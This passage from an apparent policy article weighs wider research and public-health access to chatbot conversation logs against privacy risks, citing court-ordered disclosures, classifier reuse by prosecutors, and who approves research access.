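OpenAI could look for such an effect by comparing the share of users who raised health or legal problems before and after 14 September 2026, when the Project Lily report appeared. It would have to make the same comparison for less sensitive subjects, since the product and its users change every month. A fall in the share raising health or legal problems would not show whether people had found help elsewhere or gone without it.

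### Wider access or stricter limits

One argument for wider access is that Google Flu Trends' secrecy made its errors harder to explain. Another is that companies study the questions that interest them, and outsiders may study others. Anthropic acknowledged that its partners had pursued research it would not have thought of.

The present arrangements are also hard to justify as a way of protecting privacy. The New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs won court orders for a total of 108 million logs, assuming the two sets do not overlap. The three research groups received summaries of about 750,000 conversations. A public health agency has no comparable way to demand even a count of conversations about fever. Such a count would expose users to far less risk than the disclosures that courts have already ordered.

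The first argument for stricter limits is that users did not agree to help health agencies, and most could not have foreseen a newspaper's lawyers reading their chats. Each additional copy of the logs is also something another court can demand or a thief can steal. Even aggregated access adds some risk, as the attack on a copy of Clio showed.

A classifier built for one purpose can also be used for another. A health agency might ask for a count of people seeking abortion pills to plan services, and prosecutors in a state where abortion is a crime could then ask for their names. A promise to use the classifier only for research would not protect users from a valid warrant, but the provider would have much less to hand over if it deleted the individual results after counting them.

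This objection is much stronger against sharing text or keeping labels on individual accounts than against publishing totals. If researchers couldn't read any text, they couldn't check a sample to find out how often the classifier is wrong. They could read donated conversations with the users' consent, but the error rates might not hold for people who declined to donate.

Who decides which studies go ahead also matters. In Anthropic's pilot, the company's own research team made the final decision on what to share, and the company can end the programme at any time. Under the EU's rules for very large platforms, a regulator approves the researchers, and the platform must justify any request to change what the researchers receive.
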